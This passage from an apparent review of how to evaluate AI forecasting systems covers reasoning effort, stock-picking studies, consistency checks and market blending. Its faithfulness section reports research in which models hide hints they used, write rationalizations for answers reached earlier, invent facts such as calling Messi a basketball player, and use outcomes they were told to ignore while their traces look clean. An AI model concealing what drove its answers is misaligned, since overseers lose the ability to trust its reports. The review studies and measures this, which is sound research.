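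The stock questions are also not fully independent, because news of an Iran ceasefire drove a broad rally that affected many questions resolving on April 22. The main comparisons have no significance tests, and an ordinary test that treated each question as independent would overstate the evidence.

The written reports are still useful for diagnosing errors. On stock-range questions, a model that was shown how events had unfolded rated 73% of the news items as having pushed the forecast in the right direction. By its ratings, the system overstated an item's importance much more often than it understated it. An evaluator can look for this error in a memo that gives each item a number, but can hardly find it in one that only calls a development "significant".

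### The same evidence with more reasoning

Some studies vary the amount of reasoning directly. In Prophet Arena, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.188 with minimal reasoning, 0.187 at its standard setting and 0.184 at its high setting. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.006, so extra reasoning made at most a small difference.

Cao and colleagues did find that effort mattered for an agent without a set procedure. On 90 Polymarket questions, GPT-5.4 searching and reasoning in the usual way was much less accurate at low effort, while AuditForecast stayed fairly stable and beat the market price at all three effort settings. More searching did not make up for the lack of a suitable calculation. On 142 questions, "deep research" agents, which browse many pages and write long reports, cost more per question than AuditForecast and were less accurate.

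For trading, *The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026) isolated the effect of reasoning effort by changing only the reasoning setting within each comparison. Three lightweight models, DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 100 US stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024, making 808,800 predictions in total. They saw either price statistics, news articles, or the same articles with identifying details such as company names removed. A fixed rule then bought the ten stocks with the highest scores and bet against the ten with the lowest, holding each position for five days and subtracting trading costs.

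Raising the reasoning setting from the minimum to "low" produced no reliable gain in any of the nine combinations of model and input. Six estimates were positive, three negative, and every confidence interval included zero. The largest gain was 6.2 basis points a day (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), with an interval from −7.2 to 19.6.

These results don't show that reasoning is useless, because the experiment could not have detected a realistic benefit. Chen and Wang would count a gain of 0.25 basis points a day as worthwhile, which is about 0.6% a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain, their tests needed it to be between 6 and 19 basis points a day, or roughly 16% to 48% a year. The huge number of predictions helps little, because all the predictions for a day feed into one portfolio with one return. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number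 of days, detecting a gain of 0.25 even in the most precise comparison would take this many times as much data:

(6.2 / 0.25)² ≈ 615

That is about six centuries of trading. Where outcomes are this noisy, returns alone can't settle whether a modest improvement in reasoning pays.

The amount of reasoning also changed only slightly for one of the models. Going by the paper's totals, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote about 92 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning for each batch of 25 stocks at the low setting, or fewer than four per stock. DeepSeek-Flash averaged more than 20,000 per batch across its three reasoning settings. In a smaller test covering 48 of the dates, DeepSeek-Flash did no better with maximum reasoning than with none on any of the three inputs.

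The evidence of harm comes from the same 48 dates, on which Chen and Wang ran each comparison three times. With the masked news, DeepSeek earned 9 basis points a day less with low reasoning than with none (interval −16.2 to −1.8), and low reasoning did worse in all three runs. Over the full year, though, low reasoning did slightly better, by 1.4 basis points. The loss may therefore be specific to those 48 dates, and the repeat runs can't rule that out because they cover the same market days. This was also the only one of nine such audits to show a clear effect of low reasoning. The interval implies a p-value of about 0.015, or about 0.13 after a simple correction for nine comparisons.

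*When Reasoning Fails* (Sodha, 2025) compared a reasoning model, GPT-5, with one that answers directly, GPT-4o-mini, at ranking Indian stocks by their expected return the next day. GPT-5's rankings got worse as the list grew from 5 stocks to 36, and it came last in simulated trading after costs. Ridge regression, a simple statistical method, came first. But the two models differ in much more than reasoning, and GPT-5 had the same 512-token allowance however long the list was. The regression's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was above 4, which casts some doubt on the simulation because professional funds rarely come close to that.

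### Correcting the reasoning

More reasoning may help little if it contains basic mistakes. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a live study for Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested whether a person could improve a model's picks by correcting them. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 stocks in Spain's main index. A simulated portfolio bought the five highest-scoring stocks and bet against the five lowest.

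Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk first gave the model a simple request, then a structured one that specified twelve financial indicators and their weights. In a third version, a person reviewed the structured answers and had the model fix its errors. One answer used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG instead of Amadeus IT Group. Another gave a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct figure was 0.56. The explanations read well despite such errors, a problem they call a "fluency trap".

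| Request | Average monthly return above the index | Correct predictions of which stocks would beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Structured | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Structured, with human corrections | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The corrected portfolios beat the index by a wide margin, but the study has only ten monthly observations. The reported figures imply that the monthly advantage had a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, so the typical error in a ten-month average is about 1.4 points, which is larger than the 0.8 points the corrections added. Comparing the corrected and uncorrected portfolios month by month would be more precise, since they presumably held many of the same stocks. Still, across all 35 stocks, the corrected predictions were right slightly less often than the uncorrected ones.

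Most of the improvement came from the structured request, which told the models how to pick stocks. It favored cheap, growing companies with good recent performance and news, an approach that may simply have suited those ten months. All four systems applied the same formula to the same stocks, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than four independent successes. Reviewers could also keep making corrections after the first trading day of the month. They were supposed to use only earlier information, but they might have known how prices had moved since. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk urge caution about the short sample.

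Adding companies' official filings raised the monthly advantage from 0.4% to 1.0% with the simple request, but lowered it from 3.0% to 2.0% with human corrections. Most of the drop came from DeepSeek, which often failed to read long attachments in full. A model may therefore cite an official filing without having used what it contains.

### Grades for reasoning

Prophet Arena also tested whether models that reason better forecast better. A language model graded the forecasters' rationales from 1 to 5 on their choice of sources, how well they extracted evidence, how they combined it, whether the number matched the reasoning, and how they handled uncertainty. The average grades for five models stand next to their Brier scores here:

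| Model | Reasoning grade | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 |

The best and worst reasoners were also the best and worst forecasters, and the correlation between reasoning grade and Brier score is about −0.95. Much of this comes from Llama. Without it the correlation is about −0.70, which means little with only four models left. Gemini came second for reasoning but fourth for accuracy. Human raters checked 170 of the graded forecasts and differed from the grading model by less than half a point on average, but the grades of the second and fourth models are only 0.16 points apart.

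As with human rationales, the low grade was the most informative. These results are averages for whole models, so they are a weaker guide to any single memo.

GPT-5's and Gemini's grades differed most for combining the evidence, by 0.95. They differed by 0.30 for matching the number to the reasoning and 0.12 for sources, and were the same for extracting evidence. An evaluator who mainly checked the quality of a memo's sources would have found the two models almost equal.

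### Consistent forecasts can still be wrong

One part of a system's coherence is easy to check before the outcome is known, because the probabilities it gives an event and its negation must sum to 100%. Suppose it gives a 70% chance of a ceasefire by the end of March and, in a separate conversation, a 45% chance of no ceasefire by then. These sum to 115%, so at least one of them is wrong.

The smallest adjustment that fixes this takes 7.5 points off each forecast, leaving 62.5% and 37.5%. This lowers the two forecasts' combined squared error from 0.2925 to 0.2813 if there is a ceasefire, and from 0.7925 to 0.7813 if there isn't. The gain is small, and it applies only to the pair. If the ceasefire happens, the forecast of 62.5% is worse than the original 70%. The adjustment also doesn't show whether the market's 40% is closer to the truth, because forecasts that add up to 100%, such as 95%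 and 5%, could still be badly wrong.

Other checks use the same idea. A candidate can't be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one point, and the chances of all the possible winners must sum to one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, so a large inconsistency is a useful warning that a forecast may be wrong. Yang and colleagues also improved calibration for four of five models by asking each for the chance of "yes" and the chance of "no" and combining the answers.

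Yuan and colleagues tried to make forecasts both more consistent and more accurate. For each ForecastBench question, they generated related ones, such as its negation, and had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast each question separately. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts, along with their reasoning, and revise them. The training rewarded accuracy on questions that had already resolved, consistency among related forecasts, and closeness to the original forecasts.

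On 1,587 new questions, the method improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138 (9.3%) and reduced three measures of inconsistency by 83% to 90%. Yuan and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, and tested simpler methods in its place. In the table below, inconsistency is how far forecasts that should sum to one were from that total. Negative numbers are improvements in both columns.

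| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Smallest adjustment that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 revises the forecasts to be consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |

Changes in consistency did not bring matching changes in accuracy. When GPT-5.1 only had to reconcile its own forecasts, they became perfectly consistent but less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues dropped the reward for consistency, the forecasts became much less consistent but stayed about as accurate. An evaluator who knew only that a set of forecasts was consistent could not tell which of these methods had produced it, or whether the method had made the forecasts better or worse.

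The version without the reasoning is the best evidence in these studies that a model's written reasoning can help predict outcomes. It was almost as consistent as the full method but lost most of the gain in accuracy. The text evidently helped the trained model decide which of several conflicting forecasts to believe. Unlike most readers of a memo, that model had learned from resolved questions how much to trust what it read. The text also included evidence from web searches, so the comparison can't separate the value of the arguments from the value of the facts. Averaging ten forecasts, without reading any of the reasoning, was not significantly less accurate than the full method.

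## Whether a reasoning trace shows how the model reached its forecast

Suppose the system behind the ceasefire memo arrives at 70% as soon as it reads the question, then writes two pages of reasoning that end at 70%. Those pages are a rationalization, meaning reasons written for an answer the system had already reached on other grounds. They may still contain useful facts, but the trace is unfaithful, so an evaluator who checks it step by step is not checking what produced the number.

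### Tests of faithfulness

Nobody can tell from the text of a trace alone whether it is faithful, so researchers interfere with the model and see what changes. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues put hints about the answer into the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts that language models often gave the suggested answer without mentioning the hint in their traces. In a forecasting version, researchers might add to the prompt that a well-known diplomat expects a ceasefire. If the forecast then jumps from 50% to 70%, but the trace covers only prisoner releases and troop movements, the trace has left out a cause of the forecast.

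In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. The models' traces mentioned using a hint in fewer than 20% of samples, according to *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). By contrast, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than models without that training, though the test used only one type of hint.

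The hint test may also be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. One of its checks substitutes three dots for each trace that failed the hint test. If the answer changes, the model was using the trace, even though the trace was incomplete.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' answers changed when their reasoning traces were cut short or had mistakes inserted. If a model gives the same answer despite these changes, the trace probably did little to produce it. How often the answer stayed the same varied widely between tasks. Traces mattered most on two sets of problems that involve logical reasoning, possibly because the models could not solve them any other way.

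A model may follow a misleading trace even when it doesn't need a trace to reach its answer, so the result of a test can depend on how researchers alter the trace. When Cox and colleagues replaced traces with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. More answers changed when they substituted a misleading trace. On questions about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, the misleading trace changed more than half of every model's answers, although writing out the reasoning had barely improved accuracy on those questions.

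### Answers that come before the trace

A more direct test is to look for the answer inside the model before it writes anything. Researchers do this with a probe, a small statistical model that makes predictions from the network's internal activity. In work from March 2026, Cox and colleagues trained probes on five small language models answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

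A probe's score is how often it correctly identifies which of two questions the model will answer "yes" and which it will answer "no", so guessing gives 50%. On three of the four tasks, the probes nearly always scored above 90% before the model had written any reasoning. On logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally helped most, they scored between 69% and 88%, so some of those answers apparently took shape during the reasoning.

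Cox and colleagues then pushed the models' internal activity toward the opposite answer while the models wrote. The models often switched answers, and some of their traces contained invented facts to support the new one. One model, which had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible, wrote under the push that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases the stated facts were true but the conclusion no longer followed from them. The push continued until the final answer, so it may have acted partly on the answer itself rather than on an earlier decision. It also rarely worked on the one reasoning model they tried.

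Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with reasoning models in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They could often tell from a model's internal activity, before the trace began, whether it would call an outside tool. Altering that activity reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the trace often contained a rationalization of the reversal.

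Larger reasoning models settle some answers early and work others out as they write. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe of the model's internal activations with a second language model that read only the text written so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer almost from the start, long before the second model could. On graduate-level science questions, both began near chance and improved together. The difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, the two figures were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227 respectively.

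Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also detected large shifts in the model's internal confidence. Doubt expressed in a trace may therefore be worth taking seriously, even when much of the surrounding text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

In mathematics and science, the text of a trace can affect the answer. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) studied ten reasoning models and measured the share of steps in each trace that belonged to abandoned approaches. Traces with a lower share were more often right. Choosing the trace with the lowest share from 64 attempts at each problem raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by up to 10%. Cutting the abandoned parts out of unsuccessful traces also led the models to more correct answers, which shows that the text itself influenced the results.

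Across nine models and seven benchmarks, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that a trace can mislead readers about when the model reached its answer, even when the trace improves that answer.

### What moves a forecasting model

Forecasting could resemble either recalling a fact or working through a hard science problem. The best direct evidence comes from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), which tested two models, both trained for forecasting, on questions with short answers, such as which court would hold a certain hearing. Most prompts included several news articles.

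They first made the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, answer immediately, without reasoning. On the main test set, the immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of questions. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same with or without reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

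The articles mattered far more. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, was right 86% to 94% of the time when they mentioned the correct answer and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. Some of that gap must come from easier questions, whose likely answers reporters can often name in advance. Still, these models seem to forecast more by picking an answer out of the articles than by deriving one.

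Sarfati and colleagues then removed one article at a time and compared the smaller model's forecasts and traces before and after. Of 1,303 removals, 460 changed the model's stated probability by more than five points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the trace changed no more than it would between repeated runs of the same prompt, so the article had apparently influenced the forecast without detectably changing the trace.

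The true rate could be lower, because each probability was an average of only three runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, two such averages will differ by more than five points in 35% of comparisons by chance, the same share that Sarfati and colleagues found. Some of the 107 shifts may therefore have been random, with no cause that could have appeared in the trace. The measure of change also relied on overlap in wording, which could miss a small but important edit.

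The result was very different when Sarfati and colleagues added one misleading article, written by another language model, to the prompts for 489 questions. On 81.2% of the questions, the model adopted the fabricated evidence and cited it. On 2.5%, it adopted the evidence without mentioning it, and on 14.7% it mentioned the article but did not adopt its evidence. Most of these traces were faithful by the usual standard, even though they led to forecasts based on false evidence.

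A probe offered a partial alternative to reading the trace. When the smaller model's stated confidence was about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. The probe's estimates of whether an answer was right were better calibrated, with an average error of 4.4 points compared with 9.3 for the model's stated confidence. But using a probe requires access to the network, which an evaluator who receives only a memo doesn't have.

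### Forecasts of events the model already knows about

Developers often test forecasting on past events because waiting for new ones takes time. Models may have read about the outcomes during training, so developers commonly tell them to use only what they knew before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works. The researchers gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments, 201 of which had resolved before any model's training data ended and 276 after every model's had ended. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023.

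If models could obey the instruction, they should have done about equally well on both sets. Without it, they did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of that gap in Brier score. It was least effective in politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33% of the gap, compared with 91% for business questions. Wars and elections get heavy news coverage, which probably makes their outcomes harder to suppress.

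Human forecasters on Metaculus found the two sets of questions about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the older questions weren't simply easier. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended that September, scored 0.204. The two had similar scores on questions that neither model's training data could have covered.

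Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not stop the models from using knowledge they were supposed to ignore. With both the instruction and the reasoning, the gap was 0.097 for the three reasoning models and 0.067 for the six others. The reasoning models had the larger gap even though their traces looked cleaner. An automated audit found that 99.4% of their traces were logically consistent and 98.8% made no reference to later events, compared with 96.7% and 98.2% for the other models. The second difference is tiny and three models are a small group, so the ranking could change with other models. But in both groups, almost every trace looked clean even though the forecasts still benefited from the knowledge the models were supposed to ignore.

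In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 1, 2024. In its trace, it wrote that lasting ceasefires within a year are rare and suggested 10% to 20% as a rough starting point. A reader can't tell whether the 4% came from that reasoning or from the model already knowing that the war continued.

Li and colleagues contrast this with a question about Israel and Lebanon, where the model gave 45% and a ceasefire followed. That comparison is shaky because the trace cites a report from November 2024, which is later than the date in the instruction but earlier than the model's listed training cutoff.

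Another experiment suggests why the instruction fails. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, showed a small model a question and its answer, then had it write the reasoning in between. When they told it not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer words from the answer appeared in the trace, but seeing the answer had more influence on which word came next. A writer has to keep track of an answer to avoid mentioning it. The same could happen when a model is told to ignore how a war turned out.

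### Why nobody can mark the steps

Unlike a school arithmetic problem, a forecast has no answer key for its steps. Suppose a model gives a ceasefire a chance of about 42%. It might start from a 20% base rate for similar talks and then apply a likelihood ratio of 3 for a prisoner release:

(0.20/0.80) × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 43%

Or it might multiply a 70% chance of a deal by a 60% chance that the deal holds, as Gemini did for Israel and Lebanon:

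0.70 × 0.60 = 42%

Both calculations are correct and neither method is obviously wrong. A model that had recalled the outcome or copied a market price could write either calculation afterwards by choosing inputs that produce the forecast it already had. An evaluator can check the multiplication and look up the base rate, but she can't show that a forecaster should have used the other method. She can't use the outcome to show this either, because both methods give nearly the same number.

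### The Martingale Score

Nobody can grade the individual steps of a reasoning trace, but we can test how a model's forecasts change over many questions. Yudkowsky's rule of conservation of expected evidence implies that a rational forecaster who now says 70% may move up or down, but should end at 70% on average. Statisticians call such a quantity a martingale.

Suppose a model's initial forecast is 70% on 100 questions and 30% on another 100. After reasoning, a rational model might move to 90% on half of the first group and 50% on the other half, which still averages 70%. If the first group instead averages 74% and the second 26%, the initial forecast predicts the direction of the change, which suggests that the model used its reasoning to justify its first impression.

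He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure this by fitting a straight line:

change in belief = constant + M × starting belief

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which in the example is (4 − (−4))/(70 − 30) = 0.2. A rational reasoner would score zero, apart from chance. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

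The study tested six models with three sets of instructions on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. When models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, including all 18 on forecasting questions, 15 of which were statistically significant. The forecasting scores averaged 0.037 per reasoning step, compared with 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. At a score of 0.037, two forecasts that start 40 points apart would move about 1.5 points further apart in the first step. If the gap kept growing by the same percentage, it would reach about 58 points after ten steps.

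Across He and colleagues' setups, higher scores went with worse forecasts. The trend implies that step-by-step reasoning with a score near zero has a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, while reasoning with a score of 0.04 has one worse than 0.25. The relation held when they controlled for the model or the instructions, which in one version told models to argue only for their existing view. When two copies of a model debated opposite sides of a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, though these estimates were less precise.

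GPT-4o read the traces and gave its own probability after each step, so the score measures how the text would change a reader's forecast, which may differ from what the model believes. A positive score can also come from a poor starting forecast rather than poor reasoning. If events that a model first puts at 70% happen 80% of the time, raising the forecast improves it but still produces a positive score. On average, the models' reasoning did move their forecasts slightly closer to the truth. A low score doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a model that never changes its forecast scores exactly zero.

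### Stronger beliefs and confirmation bias

A model's reasoning trace favors its first answer more when the model starts out more confident in that answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) measured this in three small models by recording the probability each gave to every option of a multiple-choice question before any reasoning. In the main analysis, when those probabilities strongly favored one option, the trace was shorter, gave less explanation of why the other options were wrong, and was more likely to end in the model's first answer. This happened even when the first answer was wrong, so reasoning helped least when the model started out confident in a wrong answer.

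Wan and colleagues then gave two models each other's rationales, choosing cases where the rationale supported a different answer from the model's own. On common-sense questions, OLMo2 adopted the rationale's answer 78% of the time when its own belief was weak and 50% when it was strong. For Mistral, the figures were 83% and 51%.

The models were small and were not answering forecasting questions, but the pattern fits the results on known events. A model that remembers an outcome has a strong initial belief, and its trace is likely to support that belief. On a question about the future with no price in the prompt, the initial belief should often be weaker, so the reasoning has more room to change the forecast. That change can also make the forecast worse, since the small models' answers depended more on the quality of the trace when their initial beliefs were weak.

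### What an incomplete trace can still reveal

Traces still have some value, though all this makes it risky to treat one as a full account of a forecast. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. A forecasting system working out the spread of a share price from several inputs may need to write out the calculation, and an error in the text would then probably carry through to the forecast.

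A trace can also expose misconduct even if it usually omits it. Suppose a model that exploits a forbidden hint mentions the hint in only 20% of its traces, and the mentions are independent of one another. Someone who reads 20 of those traces will find at least one mention with a probability of:

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

If a model mentions bad conduct in even one trace, that is strong evidence of it, but a single trace with no such mention is only weak evidence that the model behaved well. Similarly, the planted articles easily fooled the smaller forecasting model, but it usually named the false source in its traces, so a reader could have found the problem by checking that source. Such checks don't reveal influences that a model never mentions.

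### Faithful or not, right or wrong

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a trace may reflect what a model relied on and still be incorrect. Faithfulness and accuracy can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A system calculates a 29% chance that a share will pass $105, reports the calculation, and the share stays below | A model believes a planted article, cites it, and gives the wrong answer |
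| Unfaithful | A model remembers that a war continued and attributes its low forecast to base rates | Researchers push a model toward "yes", and it invents a fact about Messi to support the answer |

A probability forecast can be "right" only in the sense that the outcome given the higher probability happened. Even over many forecasts, faithful traces alone don't guarantee accuracy. If a model tosses a coin for every question, forecasts 100% for heads and 0% for tails, and reports exactly that, its traces are perfectly faithful, but its average Brier score is 0.5, twice as bad as always forecasting 50%. A model that copies the market price and writes an unfaithful but plausible trace about troop movements is exactly as accurate as the market.

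If a faithful trace leads to a wrong forecast, a reader may be able to find the cause, such as a false article or a poor base rate, and correct it. An unfaithful trace behind an accurate forecast is harder to deal with, because the record looks good and the trace doesn't show what the forecast depends on. A model that scored well on past wars by remembering how they ended can't do the same for a ceasefire due by the end of March, even if it writes an equally convincing trace.

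## How an evaluator can set the weight of a rationale

The evaluator with the ceasefire memo has to choose a probability even if she can't tell how the system arrived at 70%. She can use the outcomes of earlier questions where the system disagreed with the market to estimate how far to move from the market's forecast toward 70%, rather than rely on her impression of the memo.

### Moving part of the way

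Let b be the baseline, m the system's forecast, and w the share of the distance between them that she moves. Her own forecast is then:

b + w(m − b)

If the evaluator sets the weight w to 0, she keeps the market price, and if she sets it to 1, she adopts the system's forecast. With a market price of 40%, a forecast of 70% and a w of 0.2, her estimate is 0.40 + 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.46, or 46%.

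To estimate w, she needs resolved questions of the same kind, with the price and the system's forecast both recorded before the outcome. If o is the outcome (0 or 1) and Σ means a sum over all the questions, the w that would have given the best average Brier score is:

w = Σ(m − b)(o − b) / Σ(m − b)²

If every past case had a price of 40% and a forecast of 70%, w reduces to (q − 0.40)/0.30, where q is the share of events that happened. If 46% happened, w is 0.2. If 55% happened, w is 0.5, and the system and the market were equally accurate.

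Estimates of w vary widely between question sets. On one set of prediction-market questions, *AIA Forecaster* puts the weight on its AI system at 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1. On a harder set from heavily traded markets, the weight was 0.33, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.47. There the system's Brier score of 0.126 was worse than the market's 0.111, but a blend of the two scored 0.106. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can therefore still improve the market's forecast when the two are blended, if it makes different mistakes.

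A newer test found no such gain. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved the results four search services returned for open Polymarket and Kalshi questions in September 2026. They then had four models forecast 144 of these questions from the saved results, without seeing the price. Shortly before the events, the models' average forecast scored 0.219 and the market scored 0.176 (lower is better). Blending the two scored 0.189 with a w of 0.5 and 0.179 with a w of 0.2, a weight taken from earlier work by Danny Halawi and colleagues.

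The score of a blend is a quadratic function of w, so these figures also determine its minimum, which is at a w of about −0.1. Over all the forecasts, including earlier ones, the best w is about 0.02. But with 144 questions the margin of error is nearly 0.4 either way, so the true weight could easily be 0 or 0.2.

The weight w only has to be roughly right. If the best value is w*, using w instead adds (w − w*)²(m − b)² to the expected Brier score. When m and b differ by 30 points, using 0.2 when 0.33 is best adds 0.0015. Adopting the system's forecast outright (w = 1) when 0.2 is best adds 0.058, nearly forty times as much.

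The best weight also depends on the subject. In Tao and colleagues' test, the models came within 0.004 of the market on standard sports contracts, and almost all of their shortfall was on other questions. Lee and colleagues suggest varying the weight with the price's uncertainty and the time until the market closes. But each extra weight leaves fewer questions for estimating the others, and Lee and colleagues also note that simple averages can perform well when estimated weights are wrong.

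An evaluator needs a separate estimate of w for forecasts made with access to the market price, because these may already have moved toward the price. A weight estimated from forecasts made without the price would discount them twice. When Tao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the price, the gap between its forecasts and the market's shrank by about half. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but remained 0.010 worse than the market's.

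The past forecasts also have to have been made without knowledge of the outcome. Tao and colleagues took 60 settled questions and repeated the original searches, telling the search services to return only pages from before the event. The results from one service, Exa, all but stated the outcome on 92% of the questions. Gemini scored 0.080 with those results and 0.224 with the main service's original results. An evaluator who estimated w from forecasts like these would trust the system far too much.

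### Should a better rationale get more weight?

So far, w is the same for every memo. To test whether it should depend on quality, the evaluator can have the memos rated before the outcomes are known and fit this equation:

o − b = (w₀ + w₁z)(m − b) + error

Here z is the rating in standard deviations above average, w₀ is the weight for an average memo, and w₁ is the weight each standard deviation adds. If w₁ is zero, a higher-rated memo deserves no more weight than an average one.

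Suppose w₀ is 0.2 and w₁ is 0.05. A memo two standard deviations above average then gets a weight of 0.3, and the ceasefire forecast becomes 49%. A memo two standard deviations below average gets 0.1, and the forecast becomes 43%. Human rationales were most informative when they were bad, so she should also try a simpler rule, with one weight for the worst-rated third of memos and another for the rest. She should then compare the Brier score of the rule she prefers with that of a single w, on questions she did not use for fitting.

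The raters shouldn't see the price or the system's forecast. Otherwise they may just mark down bold forecasts, which the evaluator could do without a rationale by lowering the weight as the gap between the forecast and the price grows.

A verified factual error is different from a low rating. Her estimate of w comes from forecasts whose main facts were mostly true, so it doesn't apply to one that rests on a false claim. If the prisoner release in the memo never happened, she should set w to zero and run the system again with the correct information. If the new forecast is 48%, the usual weight of 0.2 gives 41.6%. If it is still 70%, the forecast probably didn't depend on the release. The usual weight may then apply, but the memo is a poor explanation of the forecast.

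Setting w to zero as a precaution does little harm. If 0.2 was the right weight, staying at 40% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.06², or 0.0036. A misspelled name or a wrong page number doesn't justify even that small loss, because correcting it would not change the forecast.

### How many resolved questions it takes

The table shows how many independent questions an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting each effect, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. The last three rows assume a market price of 40%.

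| What she wants to detect | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| A forecaster who is right 55% of the time, not 50% | 620 |
| A forecaster who is right 52% of the time, not 50% | 3,900 |
| A correlation of 0.19 between quality and accuracy | 215 |
| A correlation of 0.07 between quality and accuracy | 1,600 |
| A w of 0.2, with forecasts 30 points from the price | 420 |
| A w of 0.2, with forecasts 10 points from the price | 3,700 |
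| A w₁ of 0.05, with forecasts 30 points from the price | over 8,000 |

The figures for the two correlations and for w₁ come from two-sided tests, which look for an effect in either direction. The others come from one-sided tests. For a forecaster who is right with probability p, the formula is:

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The edge, p − 0.5, is squared, so an edge of two percentage points requires about six times as many questions as an edge of five.

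Many comparisons fall well short of these numbers. On 64 markets that closed during its live test, the system in *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

Tao and colleagues got 144 scored questions from a batch collected over two weeks. At that rate, 620 questions would take about nine weeks and 3,900 about a year. But only 41 of the 150 questions they selected were on topics other than sports and culture. Collecting 3,900 of those at the same rate would take nearly four years. A larger budget would help, but they found only 279 suitable questions among 6,754 candidates.

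Karvetski and colleagues estimate that scoring a short rationale for all sixty of their patterns would cost about two cents with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. An evaluator is now more likely to have too few outcomes than too few ratings.

Correlated outcomes raise all of these numbers. Ten questions about one war, for example, can all turn on the same surprise offensive. By the same formula as for forecasts of AI progress, groups of k questions whose results have a correlation of ρ multiply the number needed by:

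1 + (k − 1)ρ

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so telling a 55% forecaster from a coin flip would take about 1,740 questions instead of 620.

Tao and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping at most one question per real-world event. They also forecast each question several times and treated those forecasts as one observation when calculating margins of error. An evaluator whose questions share events can likewise treat each event as one observation. She draws events at random from her records, with repeats allowed, recalculates w, and does this a thousand times to see how much w varies.

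### When the outcome is years away

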